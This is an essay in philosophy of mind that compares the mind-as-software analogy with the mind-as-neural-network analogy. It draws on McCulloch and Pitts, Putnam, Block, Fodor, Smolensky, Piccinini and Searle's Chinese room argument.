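# Software or Neural Network: Which Is the Better Analogy for Mind and Brain?

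## What the two analogies compare

The software analogy compares the mind to a program and the brain to the hardware that runs it. The network analogy compares the brain to an artificial neural network, a web of simple processors that loosely resemble nerve cells, and the mind to the network's learned connection strengths and patterns of activity. Philosophers and cognitive scientists took up the software analogy in earnest in the 1960s. The network analogy became a serious competitor in the 1980s and gained strength after 2012, when trained networks began to outperform other programs at recognizing images and, later, at handling language.

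Both analogies try to answer the mind-body question of how thoughts, pains and intentions relate to the brain. For example, a thirsty person believes that there is water in a glass and reaches for it. Anatomists who study that person's brain find nerve cells, or neurons, exchanging electrical and chemical signals, but nothing that looks like a belief about a glass. Yet the belief seems to be real, and it seems to be part of the reason the arm moved.

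The arm's movement is harder to explain. René Descartes held that the mind is an immaterial substance, and in 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask how such a thing could move a body. Bodies move when something pushes them, which requires contact, and a soul has no surface to touch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) includes the letter and explains why the problem outlived Descartes. Most philosophers no longer posit souls, but if a brain state moves the arm, one can still ask whether it does so because it is a belief about water or only because it is a certain pattern of electrical discharge.

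Computers are an attractive analogy because the same machine can be described in two ways without anyone supposing it has a soul. An engineer can trace a chess computer's move to voltages in its circuits, and a programmer can trace it to a rule about protecting the queen. If thoughts relate to neurons in a similar way, the mind-body question begins to look manageable.

### Programs, units and weights

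A program is a set of explicit instructions that fixes in advance what a machine will do, and hardware is the physical machinery that carries out those instructions. An algorithm is a more abstract, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Long division, for example, is an algorithm that a child can follow on paper and that programmers can write in quite different languages. A physical system implements an algorithm when changes in the system carry out the steps. The software analogy is appealing in large part because one computer can run many programs and one program can run on machines with very different parts.

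A neural network, considered as a network, contains no list of instructions. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, set out its parts in terms that researchers still use. (Connectionism is the research programme that explains cognition by networks of this kind.) The simple processors are units, and each unit has a current numerical value, its activation. Connections join the units, and each connection has a strength, its weight, which may be positive or negative. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and applies some simple function *f* to the total. With three incoming connections:

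*activation* = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃)

Suppose that the three sending units have activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and that the weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.5. The contributions are then 0.8, −0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7. Let *f* be a threshold rule that sets the unit's activation to the sum if the sum is at least 0.5, and to zero otherwise. The unit's activation is then 0.7. If the second weight changes from −0.4 to −1, the sum drops to 0.4 and the activation becomes zero, even though the inputs are the same. Units in a network all follow much the same formula, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

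Training sets the weights. In the most common method, backpropagation, the weights start at random values. For each example, a training program compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the unit above should have stayed silent, a training step would lower all three of its weights, the first one most, because its sending unit was the most active. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, training typically takes hundreds of thousands of these rounds.

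A trained network is often hard to interpret because its coding is distributed, meaning that many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. Smolensky's example is a 1986 network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to turn English verbs into their past tenses. It represents the word "go" as a large pattern of activity across units for tiny phonetic features (for instance, a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it), and the same units help represent other verbs. No single unit stands for "go", whereas in a conventional program one could point to the place in memory where the word is stored.

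The two analogies therefore assign their parts as follows.

| In a person | Software analogy | Network analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Hardware: processor and memory | Units and the connections between them |
| Mind | The program, with the data it uses | The learned weights, with the activity patterns they produce |
| Learning | New instructions, or new entries in memory | Training: many small changes to the weights |
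| A passing thought | The momentary state of the running program, such as a string of symbols in memory | A momentary pattern of activation over many units |
| A thought leading to an action | The current state and the instructions together fix the next step, and in time an output | Activation spreads through the weights to the output units |

Both columns include a place to store knowledge that persists when it is not in use, such as a person's knowledge of the way home during dreamless sleep. Software stores it in the program and its data, and a neural network stores it in the weights. Smolensky himself wrote that connection strengths "play the role of the program" in a conventional computer. Olah (2022), who works on reverse engineering trained networks, extended the parallel in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Olah treats the weights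 as a compiled program, the network's layout as the processor, the activations as the contents of memory, and a single unit or a direction in activation space as a variable.

The two columns differ most in the row for learning. A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training turns a goal directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. If a trained network contains a program, nobody wrote it, and it has no comments or variable names.

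### Networks that run as software

One objection to contrasting software with neural networks is that today's artificial networks are software. A language model's weights are stored in a file, and an ordinary program running on digital chips does the multiplying and adding. Nearly all the networks people use run on digital computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* states that every network physically built so far has done so, which is a slight overstatement because engineers have also made "neuromorphic" chips whose circuits themselves behave like a network's units.

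One can also describe a digital computer as a network of very simple units, because it consists of logic gates, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 as idealized models of neurons. Each kind of machine can simulate the other, so Smolensky called the question of which machine the mind's programs are written for "a nonissue".

We can describe a language model at the level of its transistors, the code that multiplies and adds, its units and weights, or whatever procedure the trained weights carry out. The code that multiplies and adds is a poor candidate for anything like a mind. Much the same routines run whether the network has learned French or chess, and, as Smolensky observed, the symbols in such code refer to activations and weights, not to the things a person thinks about. The question of whether the mind is more like software or a network is therefore about which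 of the other levels it resembles.

### Three readings of the network analogy

People who compare the mind to a neural network may mean different things, and only some of those meanings conflict with the software analogy.

Some people who compare the mind to a neural network mean that the network is a simplified brain, with units for neurons and weights for synapses. This is a biological claim that neuroscientists can check. The resemblance is loose, because real neurons come in many kinds while units are usually interchangeable, most neurons emit discrete spikes while the units in well-known deep networks have continuous outputs, and backpropagation needs weights that can switch between exciting and inhibiting, which real synapses do not do. Smolensky declined to base connectionism on this reading, arguing that nobody knew what architecture the brain uses for most cognitive tasks. An advocate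 of the software analogy has no reason to reject this reading, because we could learn more about the hardware without learning what program it runs.

Others regard the network as hardware on which a learned algorithm runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, suggested that connectionist networks might describe the neural structures that implement a mind which, at the level that matters to psychology, manipulates symbols. Olah's comparison is similar but claims much less. It requires only that the variables inside a trained network be parts that one can understand separately, even if they don't correspond to words or to any concept people already have. On this reading, the software analogy still holds, but training writes the program instead of a programmer.

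The remaining possibility, which Smolensky held, is that the right description of the mind is in terms of units and weights. Smolensky proposed that exact and complete laws of intuitive thought hold at the level of units, and that any account in terms of concepts and rules will be incomplete, informal or imprecise, much as "the crowd moved toward the exit" is a fair but rough account of what several hundred people did. On this view, the two analogies do conflict. Smolensky wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for the research programme if symbolic programs gave an exact account of thought and networks merely implemented them.

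The disagreement is over a narrow question, whether an exact account of a network's behaviour can use meaningful parts. Smolensky was happy to call the weights a program, but denied that the items that obey exact laws are the same items that have everyday meanings, such as *water* and *glass*. A close match between units and neurons would do little to settle the question, and neither would finding that networks are good at some task.

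### Analogy and literal claim

An analogy can hold in one respect and fail in another, but the statement that the brain computes, taken literally, is either true or false. Many defenders of the computational tradition have meant it literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical theory is that the mind literally is a computing system, so the common label "computer metaphor" is misleading. The label also suggests that one could program the mind, which the theory does not require.

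In 2022 several researchers debated whether the brain is literally a computer. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence, proposed defining a computer as "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function". They argued that brains meet this definition, since even artificial neural networks can in principle compute any such function, and concluded that the long-running dispute is about what the word "computer" means.

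Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, replied that the words "can in theory" conceal the main point. A large enough pile of electronic components can also compute any computable function if somebody wires it suitably, but nobody calls the pile a computer. A computer also needs machinery that builds the right circuit when a user supplies instructions. For Brette, a computer is therefore something programmable, and the brain has no programmer. Evolution does not count as one, because natural selection acts on random changes and has no goal. The brain programs itself only in the weak sense that its structure changes, since a cat, for example, cannot rewire its brain to play chess.

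Brette also warned against assuming that whatever follows laws also runs an algorithm. The planets follow laws, and an astronomer can calculate their paths with an algorithm, but the solar system does not carry out the astronomer's steps. The same is true of the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Brette's complaint is partly about how neuroscientists write. Readers can inspect an analogy because it is an explicit comparison, but neuroscientists who write that the brain "implements an algorithm" make the comparison without stating it.

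The argument also weakens the network analogy. In an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette notes that a network model separates its weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, from its activations, which change. The modeller chooses this division. In a brain, the strengths of synapses change too. One can answer that many of them change far more slowly than neurons fire, so the division is still a useful approximation. That seems fair, but it still means that the table's split between standing knowledge and passing thought comes from the model and may fit the brain only roughly.

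Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, rejected both definitions. People computed long before programmable machines existed, often with slide rules, which are neither programmable nor universal. Maley argued that the old and new devices all manipulate representations, through a mechanism that responds only to the physical property that does the representing. A digital computer stores the number 86 as the binary string 1010110, for example with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog electronic computer can store it as 86 volts in a single circuit element. In either machine, changing the voltage in the right way counts as computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer does not, because temperature represents nothing there. The criterion also excludes elevators and light switches, which pass through discrete states according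 to rules but do not manipulate representations.

Maley's biological example is a moth that bats hunt by echolocation. A sensory organ in the moth produces nerve impulses at a rate that rises with the loudness of the bat's calls. The moth steers away from the sound when the rate is low, and flies erratically or folds its wings when the bat is close and the rate is high. The impulse rate is a magnitude that represents another magnitude, loudness, and the neural circuitry uses it to select a behaviour. Maley concludes that the moth's nervous system literally computes, probably in analog fashion, and that this claim would be refuted if brains turned out not to use representations, or not to manipulate them in the right way.

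This is clearly better than arguing about definitions, but it depends heavily on the word "represents". Someone could describe the moth's impulses as a link in a causal chain from sound to wing without saying that they represent anything. Maley admits that neuroscientists disagree about what counts as a representation, and Brette asks for an account of representation before granting that brains compute. The two are closer on the main point than their papers' titles suggest, since Brette denies that anyone can program the brain and Maley does not claim otherwise.

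Even if Maley is right, the software analogy gains only limited support. An analog device may have no program at all, and Maley suggests that in analog computation there may be no distinction between the algorithm and the physical process that implements it. The software analogy depends on that distinction, so a brain could literally compute without the mind being anything like its software.

### Three tests

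Since the literal claim does not show which analogy is better, one has to compare them on particular points. The three most important are how physical states realize mental states, how people acquire mental states, and how mental states cause things.

The software analogy suits functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causes and effects, not its material. Similarly, the same program can run on different makes of chip. How well the analogy fits depends on whether brains keep organization and material separate in the way that computers do. A brain state realizes a belief when it plays the belief's causal role on a given occasion. The risk with the network analogy is that if the same weights help to realize thousands of beliefs, it may be hard to say which physical state realizes any one of them.

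The network analogy has an initial advantage in explaining learning, since people plainly acquire much of what they know through practice rather than by having it installed. But a child who sees one Segway and hears its name immediately knows what a Segway is, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against backpropagation as a model of human learning. What the child has gained looks more like a new entry in a computer's memory than like thousands of small weight adjustments. Current language models complicate the comparison, because they can often use a new word correctly after seeing it once in their input. This changes their activations but not their weights, and the table has no row for that kind of learning.

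A good analogy should explain how the belief that there is water in the glass affects what the arm does. It should also offer some reply to the exclusion problem, the worry that the neurons are enough to cause the movement and leave the belief nothing to cause. In a conventional program, one can delete a single instruction and see what changes. In the small example above, changing one weight silenced a unit, so weights do affect what happens. But in a network with distributed coding, that weight would also help to carry many other items, and changing it would disturb them too. It is not obvious from the definitions whether removing anything from such a network could eliminate the belief about the water without changing the person's other beliefs.

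## The mind as the brain's program, 1943 to 1995

### Neurons as logic gates

The software analogy and the network analogy both come from a theory published in 1943 by Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician. In their theory, nerve cells carry out logical operations. For some years afterwards, describing the brain as a network of neurons and describing it as a computing machine seemed to be the same idea.

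McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the observation that a neuron either fires or does not, just as a statement is either true or false. In their simplified model, time passes in equal steps. A neuron fires if at least a fixed number of its excitatory synapses were active one step earlier, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing, which provides the logical operation "not". Suppose that a neuron needs two active excitatory synapses to fire. If two other neurons have one such synapse each on it, it fires only when both of them have fired, so it is an "and" gate. If they have two each, either neuron can make it fire, so it is an "or" gate.

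They applied this to a sensory illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while one that stays longer feels cold from the start. Let *H* and *C* stand for the firing of a heat receptor and a cold receptor. The neurons whose firing goes with each sensation then obey two rules:

*heat*(*t*) = *H*(*t* − 1) or [*C*(*t* − 3) and not *C*(*t* − 2)]

*cold*(*t*) = *C*(*t* − 2) and *C*(*t* − 1)

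If the cold object touches the skin only at time 0, the cold receptor fires at 0 and not at 1, so the heat neuron fires at time 3 and the cold neuron never fires. If the contact lasts for two steps, the cold neuron fires at time 2, and the heat neuron does not fire before it. McCulloch and Pitts gave a method for building a net to satisfy any of a large class of such rules, and noted that indefinitely many nets would satisfy the same rule.

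They also compared their nets with the Turing machine, an imaginary device the mathematician Alan Turing had described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules that determines what the head does next. A net with a tape and the means to scan it can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine, but a net without a tape can compute only some of them. In 1945 John von Neumann used these idealized neurons to describe the logic of a planned electronic computer.

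Learning had little place in the theory. McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning alters the connections between neurons, and described it as a change that lasts through sleep and coma. But they proved that any net whose synapses change is equivalent to one with fixed synapses and loops, in which circulating activity replaces the altered connections. They stressed that this equivalence was a mathematical convenience and did not explain how learning happens. Still, it allowed people interested in what a brain computes to set aside how the brain came to compute it. The software analogy grew out of that omission, and connectionists later made learning central again.

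### Machine tables

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam used Turing machines to explain what a mental state is. Each internal state of a Turing machine is defined by the output and the next state that each input leads to, whatever the machine is made of. Putnam proposed that mental states are defined in the same way.

A drinks machine described in *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) shows how this works. It accepts nickels and dimes, sells Cokes for ten cents and gives nickels in change. It has two states, S1 and S2, and its machine table is as follows:

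| Input | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

If a customer puts in a nickel while the machine is in S1, the machine releases nothing and moves to S2. Another nickel then releases a Coke and returns the machine to S1. The table fully defines S2 as the state that follows a nickel received in S1 and in which five more cents are enough for a drink. Block compares the states to desires for different sums of money, but adds that no functionalist thinks a drinks machine desires anything. Functionalists claim that some vastly larger table defines a person's mental states in the same way that this one defines S1 and S2.

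Putnam reached this claim gradually. According to Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software*, Putnam's "Minds and Machines" (1960) only compared the mind to a Turing machine, because the mind, unlike a Turing machine, might not be a closed causal system. In "The Mental Life of Some Machines" (1967), Putnam held that mental states can be characterized functionally, but allowed that the mind might be much more complicated than a Turing machine. "Psychological Predicates", from the same year, drops this reservation and identifies mental states with the states of a probabilistic Turing machine, whose table assigns probabilities to the possible next steps instead of fixing a single one.

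The main rivals at the time included behaviourism, which tried to define mental states by the behaviour that a given stimulus tends to produce. A behaviourist might define the desire for ice cream as a tendency to take a cone when someone offers one. But people who want ice cream will not take the cone if they believe it contains axle grease, or if they have a stronger desire to lose weight. Listing these exceptions requires mentioning other mental states, which behaviourists were trying to avoid. Putnam also argued against behaviourism by imagining a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have all the behavioural tendencies of people who do not. A machine table avoids the ice cream problem because it includes the relations among states, so that a full description of S1 has to mention S2.

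This looks circular, since one cannot describe S2 without mentioning S1 either. The solution is to define all the states at once. Block illustrates it with a deliberately silly theory, on which pinpricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replace "pain" and "worry" with variables:

*y* is in pain if and only if there are states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that pinpricks cause *x*₁, *x*₁ causes both loud noises and *x*₂, *x*₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and *y* is in *x*₁.

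The words after "if and only if" include no mental terms, only inputs, outputs and causal relations. A serious theory would have the same form but need far more clauses. Block remarks that the example also shows the weakness of the approach, because it seems easy to conceive of something that is in state *x*₁ and feels no pain.

### One role, many materials

Functionalism leads to multiple realizability. The machine table defines S2 only by its relations to coins, drinks and S1, so anything that stands in those relations is S2, whether it is a raised lever or a charged capacitor. If pain is a state of this sort, whatever plays the role of pain in a creature realizes pain in that creature. An octopus or a Martian with the right organization could therefore be in pain without having anything like human nerve tissue.

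The identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this implies that creatures with brains unlike ours cannot share our sensations or beliefs, however similar their behaviour and internal organization. This was a serious problem for the theory. Functionalists could avoid it without giving up materialism. They could agree that each particular pain is a physical event, and deny only that what all pains have in common is a physical property.

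The parts of a computer can be just as varied. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), Block described two "and" gates. One consists of two switches and an electromagnet, which closes a further circuit only when both switches are closed. The other consists of a cat on a leash and some caged mice. If one mouse comes into view, the cat pulls a little, but if two do, it pulls hard enough to lift a gate and let a third mouse reach some cheese. The two devices are computationally equivalent. The example shows that very different materials could play the same role, but not that the same kind of mind has ever arisen twice in nature. Deep networks have since provided new test cases for that question.

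In a 1974 paper on the "special sciences", meaning all sciences other than basic physics, Jerry Fodor used multiple realizability to argue that their laws need not be translatable into laws of physics. Economists, for example, look for laws about monetary exchange, but people have paid one another with shells, banknotes and signatures on cheques, and these have no physical property in common that other things lack. Every payment is a physical event, but a physicist who tried to restate an economic law would end up with an open-ended list of unlike cases joined by "or", which is not a law of physics. If beliefs and pains resemble money in this respect, psychologists can look for laws of their own without waiting for neuroscientists to restate them in neural terms.

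Block defends the same independence with an example from Putnam. A rigid round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch, because each side of the hole is only about 0.71 inches long. By tracking the molecules, a physicist could explain the failure in finer detail, and could even predict the extremely unlikely case in which they line up so that the peg passes through. But the geometrical explanation is correct, and it covers rigid pegs of any material. Rejecting it because the molecular account is more exact would also mean rejecting the molecular account in favour of particle physics, and so on, perhaps without end.

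Block cites Smolensky, who held that accounts of thought in terms of concepts and rules are only approximations, as someone who went wrong on this point. That criticism seems only partly fair. Block grants that an explanation in terms of a program also breaks down when a circuit overheats, so the program level is not exact either. The important question is how often such breakdowns happen. They are rare in a digital computer because engineers design its parts to settle into one of two states and pass quickly through anything in between, whereas nobody designed the brain to keep its higher level this close to exact.

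David Marr, who studied vision, sorted such explanations into three levels, and his scheme is widely used. The computational level covers which function a system computes, the level of representation and algorithm covers how it represents its inputs and what steps it takes, and the level of implementation covers its physical parts. Block's example is a simple multiplier. At the computational level, it takes a pair of numbers, such as 4 and 3, to their product, 12. Its algorithm is repeated addition. It sets an answer register to 0, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from the 3 and adds 4 to the answer until the 3 reaches 0, so the answer goes from 0 to 4 to 8 to 12. The implementation may be electrical, or may use gears and pulleys.

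The software analogy belongs at the middle level. Two multipliers can give the same answers in decimal notation even though one converts everything to binary first. They compute the same thing in different ways, and a psychologist who believes that the mind is software wants to know which way the mind works. Block warns that being able to describe a system at several levels does not show that the levels are real. They are real if different laws and explanations hold at each, which researchers have to find out case by case.

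The brain remained relevant to psychology under the program analogy, although some of its defenders wrote as if it did not. Block argues that an engineer given a computer of alien design, whose program nobody knows, would be a fool to refuse to open the case and look at the circuits.

### A language of thought

Putnam's machine table treats each mental state as a unit, which makes it hard to explain why the belief that grass grows is related to the belief that grass is green. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that people think in an inner system of symbols, which combine into sentences as words do. In his view, to believe that grass grows is to have a computational relation to an inner sentence that means that grass grows. To want grass to grow is to have a different relation to the same sentence. Philosophers often say that the sentence is in a person's "Belief Box" or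 "Desire Box".

The main argument for the proposal was that people can think an enormous number of thoughts that nobody has had before. Block's example is the thought that the book in front of you is closer to you than the President's shoe is to the ceiling of a museum gift shop. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, a finite number of parts is enough to form them all.

Block accepts much of this argument but does not think it is conclusive. It often assumes that only memory, attention and death limit thought, and there is no direct evidence for that. A machine with three states can count to three and start again by changing state, without writing anything down. Giving it more memory would not let it count to four; someone would have to rebuild it. People might be like that machine, as some network theories assume. Block also thinks that such arguments, including one that Fodor and Pylyshyn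 later used against connectionism, show that conscious thought uses sentence-like symbols but show little about the unconscious processing behind vision or movement.

In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett raised two objections about what a belief could be in a machine. The first concerns a chess program that regularly brings its queen out early. It seems natural to say that the program "thinks" it should do so, but none of its rules mentions this, and the habit results from many rules about other things. The second is that inserting a sentence into a person's Belief Box may not produce a belief. Dennett imagines a surgeon who inserts "I have a sister in Cleveland." On waking, the patient reports having a sister in Cleveland but cannot give her name or age, remembers being an only child, and concludes that the report was some sort of compulsion.

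Block responds to the chess case by arguing that a scientific psychology needs only beliefs that cause something. The rules already account for every move, so a further belief about the queen would add nothing. He responds to the surgery case by arguing that a sentence counts as a belief only if it fits well enough with the others to survive inspection. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory less simple. If a sentence needs the support of many others to count as a belief, a person's beliefs are less like separate entries in a file than the picture of a box suggests.

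### How a program state causes things

Functionalists thought their account explained how thoughts cause actions. The behaviourist Gilbert Ryle had denied that dispositions are causes. He held that to call glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily, and that brittleness does not cause the glass to break, just as a belief does not cause an action. Functionalists such as David Lewis held instead that a mental state is something real inside a person that is caused by stimuli and in turn causes behaviour.

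The drinks machine supports them. A nickel releases a Coke if the machine is in S2 and nothing if it is in S1, so the state affects what happens. A programmer explains a computer's behaviour in the same way, by citing a variable's value or the next instruction. The belief that there is water in the glass would be a state of this kind. It comes from seeing the glass, combines with thirst and leads the person to reach for it.

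This leaves out what the belief is about. Block illustrates the language of thought's account of meaning with a circuit that adds two binary digits. The circuit sends both digits to each of two gates. An "exclusive or" gate produces the right-hand digit of the answer, which is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. An "and" gate produces the left-hand digit, which is 1 only if both digits are 1. Given 1 and 1, the circuit produces 10, which is two in binary. The gates respond only to voltages, but the circuit adds because an engineer has arranged them so that the relations among the voltages mirror the relations among the numbers.

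On this account, the brain works similarly, with evolution and learning in place of the engineer. In Block's crude example, swimmers avoid shark-infested water because an inner symbol for "shark" triggers an inner symbol for "danger". The symbols act on each other because of their physical form, and the pattern of their effects fits what they mean. This is important for the software analogy because it shows how a purely physical process can make sense as reasoning.

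The program analogy makes mental causes seem legitimate, but it does not show that meaning causes anything. An adding circuit would produce the same voltages if they stood for nothing. At the end of his chapter, Block asks students how a belief's content can cause anything when the brain's simplest processors respond only to form. The analogy also leaves the exclusion problem unsolved, because it does not settle what mental causes contribute if physical causes are already sufficient.

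### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan that the mind is the brain's software combines claims that people can accept or reject separately. About forty years after Putnam's papers, Piccinini distinguished functionalism, computationalism and the idea that the brain stores and executes programs.

Functionalism, as Piccinini formulates it, is the claim that the mind is the functional organization of the brain. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, what each part does and how they work together. A system can have a functional organization without being a computer. A car engine, for example, has parts that work together to produce motion, including a camshaft that lifts the valves, but it does not compute anything.

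Computationalism is the claim that the brain's functional organization is computational. For Piccinini, a computing mechanism takes in strings of digits and produces other strings according to a general rule. Each digit belongs to one of a finite number of types, and the order of the digits in a string matters. A stomach does not compute in this sense, because it does not respond to a fixed list of types of bite, and digestion does not depend precisely on the order of the bites. Many pocket calculators compute in this sense, although they store no programs.

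Unlike such calculators, a computer that runs software stores instructions in its memory as strings of digits, and its processor performs different operations depending on which instruction it receives. The program is a physical part of the machine as well as a description of what the machine does. This is why one computer can edit text, play chess and forecast the weather, and can gain a new ability when someone installs a new program. People also acquire an apparently endless range of skills, and Piccinini regards this resemblance as the real source of the slogan.

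Taken literally, "the mind is software" requires all three claims. It also implies that the brain has parts that store instructions and parts that execute them. Defenders of the analogy used to treat neuroscience as irrelevant, arguing that software can run on any suitable hardware. Piccinini objects that neuroscientists have to find out whether the brain is such hardware. It would also follow, plausibly in Piccinini's view, that a brain that is not processing anything still has a mind, as a sleeping person does, as long as its programs remain in place.

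Many people who repeat the slogan mean only that the mind is the computational organization of the brain, whatever kind of computer the brain is. This weaker claim requires functionalism and computationalism but no stored program, and a neural network can satisfy it. Piccinini denies that ordinary neural networks execute programs at all, which conflicts with Smolensky's and Olah's descriptions of a network's weights as playing the role of a program. The weights determine what the network does, but nothing in it reads them one at a time as instructions. Whether this matters depends on whether the word "program" is meant to explain a system's flexibility or only to name whatever determines its behaviour.

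The distinction also limits what connectionists can prove. In 2005 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that functionalism is false because the brain is a connectionist system and does not resemble a Turing machine. Piccinini calls this a fallacy. If Churchland is right about the brain, the literal software analogy fails, but mental states may still be functional states and the brain may still compute.

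Why did so many philosophers run the claims together? In an earlier paper, Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, traced the confusion to two assumptions. One was that a functional analysis in psychology is automatically a description of a computation. The other was that everything can be described as computing. Putnam had written in 1967 that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. If that is why the mind is computational, then computationalism tells us nothing special about minds. Galaxies would count as computers too, which is the mistake that Brette warned against with the example of the planets. (Putnam and John Searle later went further, arguing that on loose standards any physical system implements any computation.)

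*Why we view the brain as a computer* (Shagrir, 2006) offers an alternative to Piccinini's criterion for separating brains from galaxies. Shagrir found that none of the usual conditions for being a computer excludes stomachs, washing machines or the solar system. All of these change according to laws that one can write as equations, and someone could interpret their states as representing numbers. Shagrir concluded that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective. Scientists treat the brain, unlike a washing machine, as a computer because they want to explain how the brain performs tasks that they define by what its signals represent.

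Piccinini rejects this appeal to representation, because engineers identify a computer's states without asking what they mean. But requiring computation to use strings of digits also has a drawback, because the claim that the brain computes then depends on whether neural signals come in a finite number of types. In 2025, Piccinini himself argued against a digital language of thought.

### Where Block thinks the analogy stops

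Block uses the slogan as the title of his 1995 chapter, but he warns that it may lead people to imagine a blank, general-purpose machine whose abilities all come from the program loaded into it. The brain is different, since much of its organization is built in. Block defends the importance of computational structure, whether it comes from software or from the way the hardware is wired. In Piccinini's terms, this is the weaker reading of the slogan.

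Block also separates intelligence from intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about things. The computer model explains intelligence by breaking an ability down into simpler ones, until the parts need no intelligence. Multiplication reduces to addition and subtraction, and addition to the operations of logic gates. The same method does not explain intentionality. Breaking down a multiplier does not explain why its states are about numbers, because the states of the adder inside it are about numbers too.

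The claim that the brain runs a program does not explain how the brain's symbols get their meanings. One proposal, which Block finds attractive, is that they get them from their role in perception, reasoning and action. Students of physics learn "mass", "force" and "energy" more or less together, by using the terms to solve problems and make observations rather than from definitions in words they already know. If inner symbols acquire meaning in a similar way, a computer could in principle have thoughts about the world. But this theory of meaning does not follow from the claim that the brain runs a program.

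### The Chinese room

Searle thought no such theory could succeed. In the BBC lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) attacked the strongest version of the software analogy, which holds that a mind is only a computer program. If this were true, Searle said, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have thoughts and feelings as long as it ran the right program.

Searle's best-known argument against it, first published in 1980, is a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and the rules specify which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. The people outside regard the inputs as questions and the outputs as answers, and the rulebook is so good that the answers could have come from a native speaker. The person has carried out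 a program for understanding Chinese but still does not understand a word of it. Searle argues that no other computer could understand Chinese just by running the program either, because running it gives the computer nothing that the person lacks.

The story illustrates a short argument. A program is defined only by the form of its symbols. Minds have contents, such as thoughts about Kansas City or cold beer. Form alone is not enough for content, so running a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind.

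The main reply is that the person in the room is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese. On this view, the person is like a computer's central processor, which nobody should expect to understand Chinese by itself. Searle answers that the whole system has no more access to the meanings than the person has. Elsewhere he adds that someone could memorize the rulebook and do all the work mentally. The system would then consist only of that person, who still would not understand Chinese.

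Block thinks this answer fails. A company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if one of its employees never has. In the same way, the system may understand Chinese even if the person does not. Memorizing the rulebook hides the other parts of the system but does not remove them. Block imagines someone who has memorized it and works as a Chinese speaker from nine to five. During those hours, the body converses in Chinese and may express plans to become a magician. At five, the English speaker goes home, and the plans do not come up again until morning. On Block's view, two systems share this body, and the English one is unaware of the other's thoughts.

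That description is coherent, and it shows that the person's ignorance is not evidence against the Chinese system's understanding, but it does not prove that the system understands anything. The remaining dispute is about Searle's premise that form is not enough for content. Anyone who thinks that symbols get their meaning from their role will reject the premise, at least when the role includes connections to the outside world. Some critics therefore proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that the person shuffling symbols inside the robot's skull would still not know which of them came from the cameras. This reply again draws a conclusion about the whole system from what one part of it doesn't know, and the inference is no stronger here than before.

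Searle also argues, independently of the Chinese room, that simulating something is different from duplicating it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated fire doesn't burn down a warehouse. He sees no reason to expect a simulated mind to be a mind.

The best reply is that simulating some things, unlike simulating a storm, produces the real thing. If one computer simulates another doing arithmetic, the arithmetic gets done. A distinction in Block's chapter explains why, although Block does not direct it at Searle. Water is a structural kind, defined by its composition, while a mousetrap is a functional kind, defined by what it does. A simulation can reproduce a functional kind if it has the right organization and the right connections to the world. A simulated mousetrap, for example, would have to be able to catch real mice. Block has no doubt that intelligence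 is a functional kind. If so, a good enough simulation of intelligence, suitably connected to the world, would be intelligent.

The Chinese system may think, but Block doubts that it feels like anything to be that system, because consciousness may depend more on how a brain implements its symbol processing than on the processing itself. If so, two systems could run the same program while only one of them felt pain.

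## Connectionism and the proposal to replace the computer metaphor, from 1986

In the 1970s the software analogy influenced how psychologists interpreted their experiments. Many assumed that the mind, like the computer programs of the time, works through a fixed sequence of steps. If a volunteer took 750 milliseconds to recognize a word and press a button, they tried to divide that time among stages for encoding the word, comparing it with memory, deciding and responding. James McClelland, then a young psychologist, describes this approach in *The Emergent Mind*, a 2025 podcast episode from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute about the book of the same name that he wrote with Gaurav Suri.

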